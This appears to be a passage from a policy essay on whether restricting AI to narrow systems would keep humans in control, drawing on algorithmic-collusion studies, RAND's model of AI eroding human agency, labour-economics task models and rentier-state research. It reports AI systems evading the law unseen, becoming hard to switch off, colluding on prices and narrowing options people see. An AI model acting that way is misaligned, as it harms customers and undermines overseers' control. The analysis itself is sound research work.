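Firms also choose which AI systems to buy and copy, and their choices affect what later systems are like. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety treats this process as a form of evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems already meet these conditions, since firms use different systems,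 developers build new ones from old ones, and successful designs attract imitators.

Hendrycks expects this process to favour systems with undesirable traits. A system told "don't break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second may earn more and spread further. He also expects people to check AI decisions carefully at first, then stop for the sake of efficiency after months or years without finding a mistake.

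Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology is the web browser, so the three conditions do not require general AI. However, he considers selection worrying mainly when it acts on agents that behave flexibly, act autonomously and influence the world directly. A narrow system can act autonomously and influence the world directly, but it is flexible only within its domain, so it is much less likely to deceive its owner or plan to gain power. It could still spread by being difficult to remove. Hendrycks points out that a system deeply integrated into daily operations will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, and an ordinary payroll program can last for decades this way.

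*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on this argument, calls AI "selfish" even when it helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AI, because this reduces human control. A narrow tool for designing AI models would fit that description. But the word then covers almost any useful technology that people understand poorly, and we learn little from it about whether they could still stop using the technology.

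### Evidence from pricing algorithms

Pricing software is the best available test of what happens when people delegate a decision to a very narrow system. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two pricing algorithms in a simulated market and let them compete repeatedly. The algorithms used Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates the value of each action in each situation and corrects the estimate after every attempt:

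new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × best Q in the next situation]

Here s is the situation, a is the price the algorithm chose, α is the speed of learning, and δ is again the weight on future profit. Each algorithm could choose from 15 prices and stored only the last price each firm had charged. This gave it 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 values to learn. It had no other information, could not communicate with its rival and was not instructed to collude.

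Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of settings. They measured profit gain, which is 0 per cent if the firms earn what they would under ordinary competition and 100 per cent if they earn as much as a monopoly. The average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. The algorithms had learned to punish price cuts. If one undercut the other, the other also lowered its price for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the higher level. The two chair makers could use a similar threat to preserve human review, but in these sessions it kept prices high at the customers' expense.

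The threat of punishment seems to be essential. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the discount factor δ from 0.95 to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered much less, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent, and the coarse spacing of the available prices could account for most of that. Algorithms without memory also gained little. With three or four firms, the algorithms colluded less than with two, but still substantially.

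The main weakness of the experiment is how long learning took. At the midpoint of the settings, the algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is roughly 19 months at one price change a minute and over 2,300 years at one a day. Real markets rarely stay the same for that long, although prices began to rise much earlier. Later simulations relaxed some of the other assumptions. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues found that the algorithms can still learn to collude when they cannot observe each other perfectly, though a fall in demand may then set off a price war by mistake. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports high profits when demand changes and the algorithms can see the change. Profits were higher than under constant demand when the algorithms put little weight on the future, and lower when they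 put a lot of weight on it.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in real markets by studying petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from the stations' behaviour. Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017.

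Stations that buy the software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their profits. To deal with this, the team used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that head office was supporting adoption, and estimated that adoption with this support raised margins by about 15 per cent. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did. Stations in these fully automated markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The quick response to price cuts resembles the punishment in the simulations, although the team found no direct evidence that any company broke competition law.

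Clark and Ershov also report that, according to the software's makers, a large majority of customers let it set prices without human intervention. The makers have an interest in presenting their product as reliable, but their claim is some evidence that firms do give up human review when a narrow system can do the job.

In the delegation game, both chair makers lose when both delegate, whereas the German petrol stations gained together and drivers paid for it. Competition may still have encouraged the first stations to adopt, since an early adopter could win customers without a higher margin. Once every station in a market had adopted, however, no owner had a financial reason to bring back human review. Delegation may therefore last longer when it harms outsiders than when it harms the firms themselves.

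The harm was also limited. Owners still chose profit as the goal and could turn the software off, and higher petrol prices are far less serious than a permanent loss of human influence. A shared supplier could make the effect larger. By 2023, tenants and others had filed more than 20 US lawsuits against RealPage, which makes pricing software for rented homes, alleging that the software let landlords coordinate higher rents.

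### Measuring who decides

Researchers need a way to tell when many such small changes add up to a serious loss of control. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose one in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whatever everyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

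Moon and Boudreaux track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. AI can change these in three ways. Disenfranchisement means that fewer people take part in decisions, enfranchisement means that AI systems join the deciding group, and agenda control means that AI shapes which options reach the people who decide.

For example, suppose five people on a bank's loan committee decide by majority vote.

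| Committee | Minimal decisive coalitions | Coalitions made up only of people |
|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 groups of three | 10 |
| Two people leave and nobody replaces them | 3 groups of two | 3 |
| AI systems take two of the five seats | 10 groups of three | 1 |
| Five people vote on a shortlist chosen by AI | 10 groups of three | 10 |

In the third row, people still hold most of the seats. But if the two AI systems always vote alike, they need only one person's support, while the people can overrule them only if all three agree. The last row looks the same as the first, but if the software has reduced 40 applications to a shortlist of five, no majority of the committee can approve any of the other 35. To detect this, an analyst would have to include the software when counting decisive coalitions, and count them over all 40 applications. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*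 (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle route, because people never learn about the options the AI left out.

A narrow system can take all three routes. A credit-scoring program could approve small loans on its own, cast a vote on large ones, or draw up the shortlist. Agenda control is probably the easiest route, because ranking a long list is a bounded task that people are glad to hand over. Enfranchisement is more limited, because a loan-scoring system could not usefully vote on other committee business, such as a harassment complaint or a merger.

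The model also has an end state, in which there is only one minimal coalition and it is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to leave this state. AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive. But a jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, the whole jury, so whether humans have lost control also depends on who the coalition's members are.

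Many narrow systems could also take control away from people without reaching this end state. Suppose one system settles all of a bank's loans, another its staffing and a third its investments. People would then make none of these decisions, even though no single coalition decides everything. One warning sign Boudreaux suggests is whether an AI handles one task or many, which measures the generality of a single system. The bank would look safe by that measure. His other signs would be more informative here, such as how often people override an AI's recommendation and how much time they have to decide.

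### Reasons to keep people in charge

Firms do not always gain by removing people, and the payoffs in the delegation game would change if mistakes were expensive enough. Suppose having a person check a decision costs $2, and the system makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 decisions. If a mistake costs $5,000, a perfect reviewer saves an average of 50 cents per decision, so the firm will stop checking. At $500,000 per mistake, the reviewer saves an average of $50 per decision, well above the $2 cost. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, warns that failures by AI agents can cause financial loss or disrupt critical processes, and recommends automated monitoring that stops the agent or refers the problem to a person. People would then see only the cases the monitor flagged.

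When narrow systems are superhuman at their tasks, quality is a weaker reason to have humans review their decisions, because reviewers may introduce more mistakes than they catch. Roughly the same thing happened with human players in advanced chess.

Liability and trust can give firms a reason to keep human reviewers even when the reviewers are no better than the machine. If the law makes a firm pay for harm caused by unreviewed decisions, and the expected cost is more than 2, both chair makers will keep their reviewers. The same is true if customers will pay enough extra for human judgement, as some patients might at a hospital. According to policy research cited in Critch's forum post, there are historical precedents for races to the top as well as to the bottom, and competition is likely to work differently from one industry to another. But a firm can often satisfy a court or a customer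 with a person who signs everything. If a reviewer has approved 10,000 price changes and rejected none, the system may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading, and nobody can tell which from the number alone.

These reasons are also strongest for decisions that are rare, expensive or hard to compare with earlier ones. The strict version of the regime already leaves many of those decisions to people, because narrow systems are hardest to build for them. Firms have little reason of their own to keep a reviewer for frequent, cheap and easily measured decisions, and neither version of the regime requires them to.

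## Would people keep their economic leverage if AI stayed narrow?

The furniture firm still needed 20 of its 200 employees after narrow systems took over 90 per cent of the working hours. Those 20 might become very well paid, or they might have to accept whatever the firm offered because their 180 former colleagues could do the same work. Most economic models of automation are based on coverage, meaning how many tasks machines can do, regardless of how many different machines do them. They therefore suit a world of narrow systems fairly well.

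### How automation changes labour's share of income

Economists often analyse automation with a task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. It divides production into tasks, such as cutting wood, checking invoices and answering complaints, and assigns each one to people or machines. When automation moves a task from people to machines, it pushes wages down because the displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks. But it also pushes wages up, because cheaper production lets firms make more and so need more of the remaining human tasks.

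The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. For a chair maker, the elasticity is high between oak and beech, which can replace each other, and close to zero between seats and legs, because extra seats cannot make up for missing legs. More exactly, the elasticity is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the ratio of their prices changes by 1 per cent. Inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

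Suppose an economy has only two inputs, human tasks (H) and machine tasks (M), with weights a and b that add up to 1. If the elasticity is σ, and each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, then:

labour's share = a × H^ρ / (a × H^ρ + b × M^ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If a is 0.1, b is 0.9 and both inputs start at 1, labour receives 10 per cent of income. The weights are shares of income, and they match the shares of tasks only if every task starts with the same amount of input. Suppose machine input then rises a hundredfold while human input stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so the machine term shrinks from 0.9 to 0.009 and labour's share rises to 0.1/0.109, or about 92 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, so the machine term grows to 9 and labour's share falls to 0.1/9.1, or about 1 per cent.

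Output in this economy is (a × H^ρ + b × M^ρ)^(1/ρ), which gives the other figures in the table.

| Effect of a hundredfold rise in machine input | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | From 10% to 92% | From 10% to 1% |
| Total output | 9 times as high | 83 times as high |
| Total wages | 84 times as high | 9 times as high |
| Output lost if half the workforce strikes | From 9% to 48% | From 6% to 0.6% |

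With the lower elasticity, output would fall to zero if everyone stopped working, because the machines can't produce anything without people. With the higher one, wages still rise ninefold, but a strike by the whole workforce would reduce output by only about 2 per cent. People would be much richer but almost dispensable, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

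Both results change if machines take over the last human tasks as well. People can still work, but no employer will pay them more than a machine would cost. As the number of machines grows, labour's share falls towards zero with either elasticity. So when the elasticity is low, labour receives nearly everything as long as production depends on a few bottleneck tasks that only people can do, but nearly nothing once machines can do those tasks too.

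The evidence so far favours a low elasticity. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a value of 0.3, partly because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1. They also find that the share of US business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect if computers and other inputs are complements. But this evidence comes from economies in which many tasks still needed people. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that people and machines switch from complements to substitutes once machines can do every essential task. They define the technology that would cause this switch as "a suite of AI algorithms", so in their account, too, it need not be one general system.

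### Wages before full automation

A remaining bottleneck does not always protect wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. People can do all tasks, and the tasks are complements.

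As machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the rest. Labour remains scarce, and earns more than the machines do, only if

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. If an entire economy resembled the furniture firm, with Φ at 90 per cent, it would need more than nine units of capital for each unit of labour. At 99 per cent, it would need more than 99. Below this threshold there are too many workers for the tasks that only people can do. Some have to compete with machines, and wages fall to what a machine earns. The elasticity does not affect the threshold, so even very strong complements offer no protection once the economy has crossed it.

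Korinek and Suh illustrate this with ten units of capital per unit of labour and an elasticity of 0.2. Wages grow rapidly until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. They begin to fall soon afterwards, and have lost about 85 per cent of their value by the time machines can do 91 per cent. People are still essential for the other 9 per cent of tasks, but too many people are available to do them.

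In reality, investors would respond to automation by building more machines, which makes labour scarcer again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital growth, and simulate four versions. They define AGI as AI that can perform all the tasks people can, which amounts to full coverage.

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Some tasks are always too complex for machines, and a constant fraction of the rest falls to them each year | Rise indefinitely |
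| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within five years | Collapse much sooner |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then recover and grow with output |

In the aggressive scenario, the collapse begins in year 3, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). The last scenario is probably the closest to a strict narrow-only regime. Narrow systems would quickly take over the common, well-defined tasks, and the ban would help preserve a tail of other tasks. Korinek and Suh suggest that such a tail might exist for legal or cultural reasons. If this is the right comparison, people could eventually regain their leverage, but only after a period of very low wages in which they might also lose political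 influence.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends the task model to a world after AGI. It assumes that computer systems can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, without which growth would eventually stop, and supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. (He calls work a bottleneck even after machines can do it, which is broader than the sense used here.) Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work stays entirely with people because the computing power it would need is worth more elsewhere.

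Wages then depend on how much computing power a worker saves. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes computing power worth $40, nobody will pay the nurse more than $40 for that hour, however rich the economy becomes. The economy keeps growing with computing power, so labour's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo illustrates the scale with a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴ operations per second for all computers. Eight billion human brains, at 10¹⁸ each, come to about 10²⁸.

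Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy their work must be worth at least that much. This result is largely consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, where wages rise above the level they had without any automation and then fall back to it. Restrepo's baseline is an economy without any computing. Neither model guarantees that people will earn as much as they do today, and Restrepo's result concerns workers as a group. It also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If a zone without AI had to compete with data centres for land and energy, its members could end up poorer, although Restrepo thinks AGI would help to expand the supply of both.

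People may lose economic leverage even if their wages hold up. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, whereas after AGI they "would not be missed". His proof depends on machines being able to do all bottleneck work, so it applies to a world where AI stays narrow only if narrow systems can collectively do all of that work.

### Seventy years of narrow machines

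Until recently, nearly all automation was narrow. A welding robot, for example, cannot keep accounts. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by machines in the US private business sector rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, which means machines took over most of the tasks that people still did in 1950. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 per cent, so labour's share fell by just seven percentage points.

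Two forces nearly cancelled each other out. Each newly automated task moved income from labour to capital. But machines also became better and cheaper at the tasks they already did, and because tasks are complements, this moved income back to the people doing the remaining tasks. In the car industry, where robots took over spot-welding and spray-painting, capital received 52 per cent of income in 2017. It received about 66 per cent in farming in 2021 and about 26 per cent in retail in 2017. Decades of narrow automation reduced labour's share by very different amounts, but it did not come close to zero in any sector studied.

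The task figures are rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate when machines took them over, and they call their results preliminary. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, their figure for how much faster machines improved than people falls to almost zero.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's future share of income depends heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, capital's share eventually falls to zero. If machines can do every task, it rises to 100 per cent. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share settles at around 37 per cent. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines improve at their past average pace, growth is almost the same in all three cases for about 75 years. Steady growth today therefore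 doesn't show that some tasks will always need people.

They also calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that now earn a third of all income, total output would rise by only about 18 per cent, because the other tasks would hold it back. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously people take such bottlenecks. The disagreement also matters for leverage, because a bottleneck gives power to the people who can relieve it.

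### Would the ban preserve bottleneck tasks or only delay their automation?

Past automation suggests that people would lose their economic leverage slowly. In Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, machines would take over half of the remaining tasks every 41 years, and the human share would fall from 19 per cent in 2023 to 3 per cent after about 110 years. At the computer industry's pace of 4.2 per cent a year, the same fall would take about 44 years. Superhuman narrow systems would be more capable than past machines, so they may take over tasks even faster than that.

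High wages at a bottleneck also give developers a reason to remove it. In the earlier example of a rare task, a $300,000 narrow system takes 20 years to repay its cost. If pay for the task rises tenfold, so does the saving, and the system repays its cost in two years. But if people have to build the system by hand and their pay also rises tenfold, the system costs $3 million and again takes 20 years to repay. The outcome depends on whether building narrow systems is itself a bottleneck. The strict version makes this more likely because it rules out general coding assistants, but it still permits a narrow system for writing or testing software.

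The ban may do more to protect new tasks. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine old mental operations. Prompt engineers, for example, decide what output they want, read the result and judge whether to try again, all of which people did before the job existed. In their model, once machines can do an operation, they can do it in any job. That assumption is reasonable for a general system, but developers of narrow systems would have to automate "judging the result" separately in each domain.

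Suppose new tasks equal to 1 per cent of all tasks appear every year, people do them at first, and narrow systems take over 4 per cent of human tasks each year. The share of tasks people do then settles at 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If a general system took over half of all human tasks each year, that share would settle at about 2 per cent. Generality in a single system would therefore affect workers' leverage by changing how fast machines learn new work, even if narrow systems could eventually learn any particular task.

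The strict version also creates a legal bottleneck by reserving orchestration for people. Korinek and Suh consider a similar case, "nostalgic jobs" such as priest and judge, which a society might keep human even when machines could do them. They find that enough of these jobs can keep wages growing. A ban on automated orchestration could reserve far more work for people than nostalgic jobs do, since nearly every firm has to combine results from different domains. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a small example of such work. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

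Such a rule protects wages only if the reserved work takes real time or skill. If the furniture firm's manager only has to click to approve each step that software suggests, almost any adult could do the job, and one person could do it for many firms. Because the law requires human approval, a strike by everyone doing this work would stop production, but employers would have many replacements for each striker.

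Reserving work for people also sacrifices more output over time. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the US private business sector would have lost at least 87 per cent of its productivity growth between then and 2023. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, leaving labour with nearly all the income from a much poorer economy. A narrow-only regime is less drastic because it allows new narrow systems, but the tasks it reserves would hold back output more and more as the other machines improved. Growiec and Prettner doubt that slow human decisions could survive this pressure for long, since anyone who removed them would gain so much.

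The loose version offers little protection of this kind. Under human oversight, software could connect the systems, and weaker general systems could do many of the tasks that are too rare to make a narrow product profitable. People would still oversee the work, but the number of overseers would not have to grow with the economy. If their approval became a formality, workers would be in nearly the same position as if machines did everything.

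### Many workers or a few specialists?

Most people can lack leverage even when labour's share of income is high. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, labour receives 92 per cent of income after machine input rises a hundredfold. But if some workers cannot do the bottleneck tasks and can only do what machines also do, their pay falls by more than 99 per cent, because machine work is now so abundant that an extra unit of it is worth very little. With an elasticity of 2, their pay falls by only 9 per cent. These workers therefore do worst in the case where labour as a whole does best.

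Korinek and Suh find a similar split when they let workers differ in skill in their model. A shrinking fraction of "superstar" workers can earn ever higher wages while automation devalues most of the workforce. Restrepo expects this split to be worst when better algorithms, not more computing power, set the pace of automation. Firms then adopt each new system as soon as it works, and whole groups of workers suddenly lose income, while workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do earn a temporary premium. A narrow-only regime with plentiful computing power would look much like this, because each new product would automate one kind of work.

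A few thousand specialists who could stop an economy would have great power, but they would not necessarily use it to help anyone else. An employer could pay them generously, train replacements, or negotiate with them separately. A government might also collect most of its income tax from them, which would give it less reason to listen to everyone else.

How widely people share the remaining leverage depends on which tasks narrow systems do not automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include caring for a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, and running a kindergarten class. Millions of people do such work or could learn it. It also seems to require one worker who can do many different things. A kindergarten teacher may have to settle a quarrel, clean up a spill and notice that a child is ill within five minutes, and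 a separate machine for each task would be of little use without some way to decide which to send. A ban on general systems, including general-purpose robots, might therefore protect this kind of work better than it would protect office work, where information moves easily from one program to another.

But if workers from every automated office tried to become electricians and carers, they would bring down pay in those jobs too. Those jobs would be less crowded if people spent their higher incomes on much more care and building work. The threshold from Korinek and Suh's model applies here too, and a country with plenty of capital would be better placed to stay above it.

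### Labour-market evidence from 2026

Labour's share of US output was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 per cent in the same quarter. It had peaked at about 58 per cent in 1970, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. These figures fit poorly with the long-run stability at around 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues describe, although the measures are not identical.

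AI explains at most part of the fall in labour's share. The decline began in the 1970s and sped up in the 2000s, and the Hindustan Times article lists other likely causes, including globalisation, weaker unions, cheaper computers and the growth of very large, productive companies. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the recent divergence between wages and profits largely predate the AI boom. Corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2 per cent of domestic income in the third quarter, up from an average of 9 per cent in the year before the pandemic. High profits can lower labour's share even if machines take over no new tasks, so the share alone is a poor measure of automation.

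Payroll data show more directly who is losing work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work AI could do. After November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

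They found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI mostly to replace tasks, while employment was stable or rising where AI mostly helped workers. Pay changed little, contrary to the simplest task models, in which everyone keeps working and wages adjust. Someone who never gets a first job has no work to withdraw in a strike, so leverage could decline without any fall in average pay.

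Other economists disagree about the cause. Economists at Google blamed interest rates for the original 2025 result, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains after they control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. They acknowledge that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, that it shrinks when they control for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. Several studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, including work by Gimbel and colleagues and by Eckhardt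 and Goldschlag, found no widespread decline in exposed occupations, which is compatible with a loss confined to the young.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of narrow AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* measures exposure mainly through GPT-4's ratings of which tasks language models could speed up or take over, and through counts of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Both measures concern general models that the strict version would forbid. The gap might therefore be much smaller under a ban, or it might return as developers built narrow replacements. The young workers' losses were largest in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can write down and check, and narrow systems are easiest to train on tasks that use such knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in earlier waves of technology, people kept their jobs and earned more because human abilities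 are so general. Under the strict version, people would still have that advantage over every machine they competed with.

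## Could narrow systems weaken people's political and cultural leverage?

Governments have needed people's general abilities as much as firms have. They have needed taxpayers, soldiers, officials, and people who mostly obey the law without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this dependence helped make states more inclusive and responsive. A state that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that needed motivated soldiers had a reason to extend political rights. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan also invested in education for their own purposes, which helped prepare the way for democracy about two generations later.

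If states granted rights partly because they needed citizens, they might withdraw those rights once they no longer need them. The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which funds itself with income from a resource such as oil and so depends much less on taxpayers.

### Evidence from oil states

A government that relies on oil revenue and collects little tax has less reason to bargain with the public, and it can spend that revenue on keeping the elite and the army loyal. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the research, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

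The main challenge came from Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Most earlier studies compared oil-rich countries with other countries, which may differ in other ways that affect democracy. Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but find a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took much of the oil income until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured it.

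There are also regional exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. In a 2018 version of the review, Ross acknowledges that researchers disagree considerably about the mechanisms. The claim that oil helps autocrats survive therefore has better support than the claim that it does so by making them less dependent on taxpayers. Neither claim has much bearing on established democracies, and Norway has remained one despite its oil.

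The comparison with AI is imperfect. Norway's government still needs Norwegian workers, soldiers and officials, because oil replaces only their taxes, whereas AI could replace their work too. On the other hand, a country whose AI profits go to foreign companies would resemble an oil state before the 1970s. Its government would lose wage taxes without gaining an independent income.

Governments depend on their people for tax revenue, and narrow systems could weaken this dependence more easily than any other. Suppose a government raises 80 of every 100 units of revenue from wages and household spending, and 20 from company profits. If automation halved the revenue from wages and spending and doubled the revenue from profits, each source would supply 40 units. The result would be the same whether the profits came from one general model or a thousand narrow products, although the fall in wages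 depends on how much work those products cover.

### Police, soldiers and officials

Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot do too much harm to the people from whom it recruits its security forces, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Refusing orders can matter just as much. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

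An armed drone needs very little generality to patrol a square and fire at anyone who crosses a line, and it will not refuse to do so. Distinguishing a rioter from a passer-by is difficult, but how accurately a weapon must do this depends on how much its owner minds killing the wrong person. A ruler about to lose power might be willing to use an error-prone weapon that a democratic government might find unusable. The state also has advantages at home that it lacks abroad, such as maps of every street and a photograph of nearly every adult.

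With narrow weapons, a ruler would still need people in the security forces but could much more easily choose ones who would obey. Suppose a ruler needs 10,000 officers to hold the capital, and 50,000 people are fit to serve, but only 5,000 of them would fire on a crowd. An order to fire is then likely to fail. If drones and cameras mean that only 1,000 officers are needed, the ruler can fill every post with people who would obey. Those officers would have great power over the ruler, since they could demand favours or stage a coup, but they would have little reason to use it for anyone else's benefit. General AI might let the ruler do without them too.

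Some of this work is already moving to general systems. Police in Chinese cities increasingly sit in command centres where AI filters the data on their screens. Language models are taking over from the human officers who directed street units from these centres, according to *O estado de vigilância impulsionado por IA da China* (2026), the Portuguese translation of a *Journal of Democracy* article. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government had misused its Claude models, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). The strict version of the regime would forbid both uses if governments applied it to their own police and spies. The loose version would do much less, because it allows composites under human oversight, and a secret police force can easily assign someone to oversee them.

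| What the state needs | What narrow systems could do | What takes broader judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Earn taxable profits, assess and collect tax | Decide whom to tax and how much |
| Force | Recognise faces, forecast where trouble is likely, patrol with drones | Make sense of a new kind of movement, infiltrate it, negotiate with it |
| Administration | Process benefits, permits, licences and fines | Draft laws, settle cases that fit no category |
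| Compliance | Detect breaches of particular rules | Persuade people that the rules are fair |

Automated administration would also remove much of the discretion officials have when they interpret rules. A sympathetic official can sometimes help a family that missed a deadline, but a narrow system that only checks dates can't. Governments could automate most routine decisions one office at a time, much as the furniture firm did with its departments. They would still need people to write the rules and handle cases the rules don't cover, but far fewer than a modern civil service employs.

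Voluntary compliance is harder to replace. Chen and Zhan's *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* combined fieldwork in China with two national surveys that happened to coincide with pilot surveillance projects. Newly introduced surveillance made people considerably more compliant. The effect faded as people got used to being watched and reconsidered the risk of breaking the rules, and stronger surveillance did not restore the effect to its initial level. A state that relied on machines alone for compliance might therefore have to keep punishing people, which takes staff or more machines.

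### Face recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of a narrow technology. It examines whether local governments in China buy face recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. A face-recognition system is narrow by almost any definition because it only matches images to identities.

Beraja and colleagues combined three sets of records. They took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news, and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 from the finance ministry's register. They then matched the contracts to 7,837 firms that make face-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to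 cover at least 30 million people.

Police forces bought more after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a district roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. But some other change, such as rapid growth, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues looked for unrest caused by the weather. People are less likely to gather in a thunderstorm, and bad weather can also cause hardship. They used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. This weather-related unrest had a larger effect on purchases, at 0.35 to 0.38.

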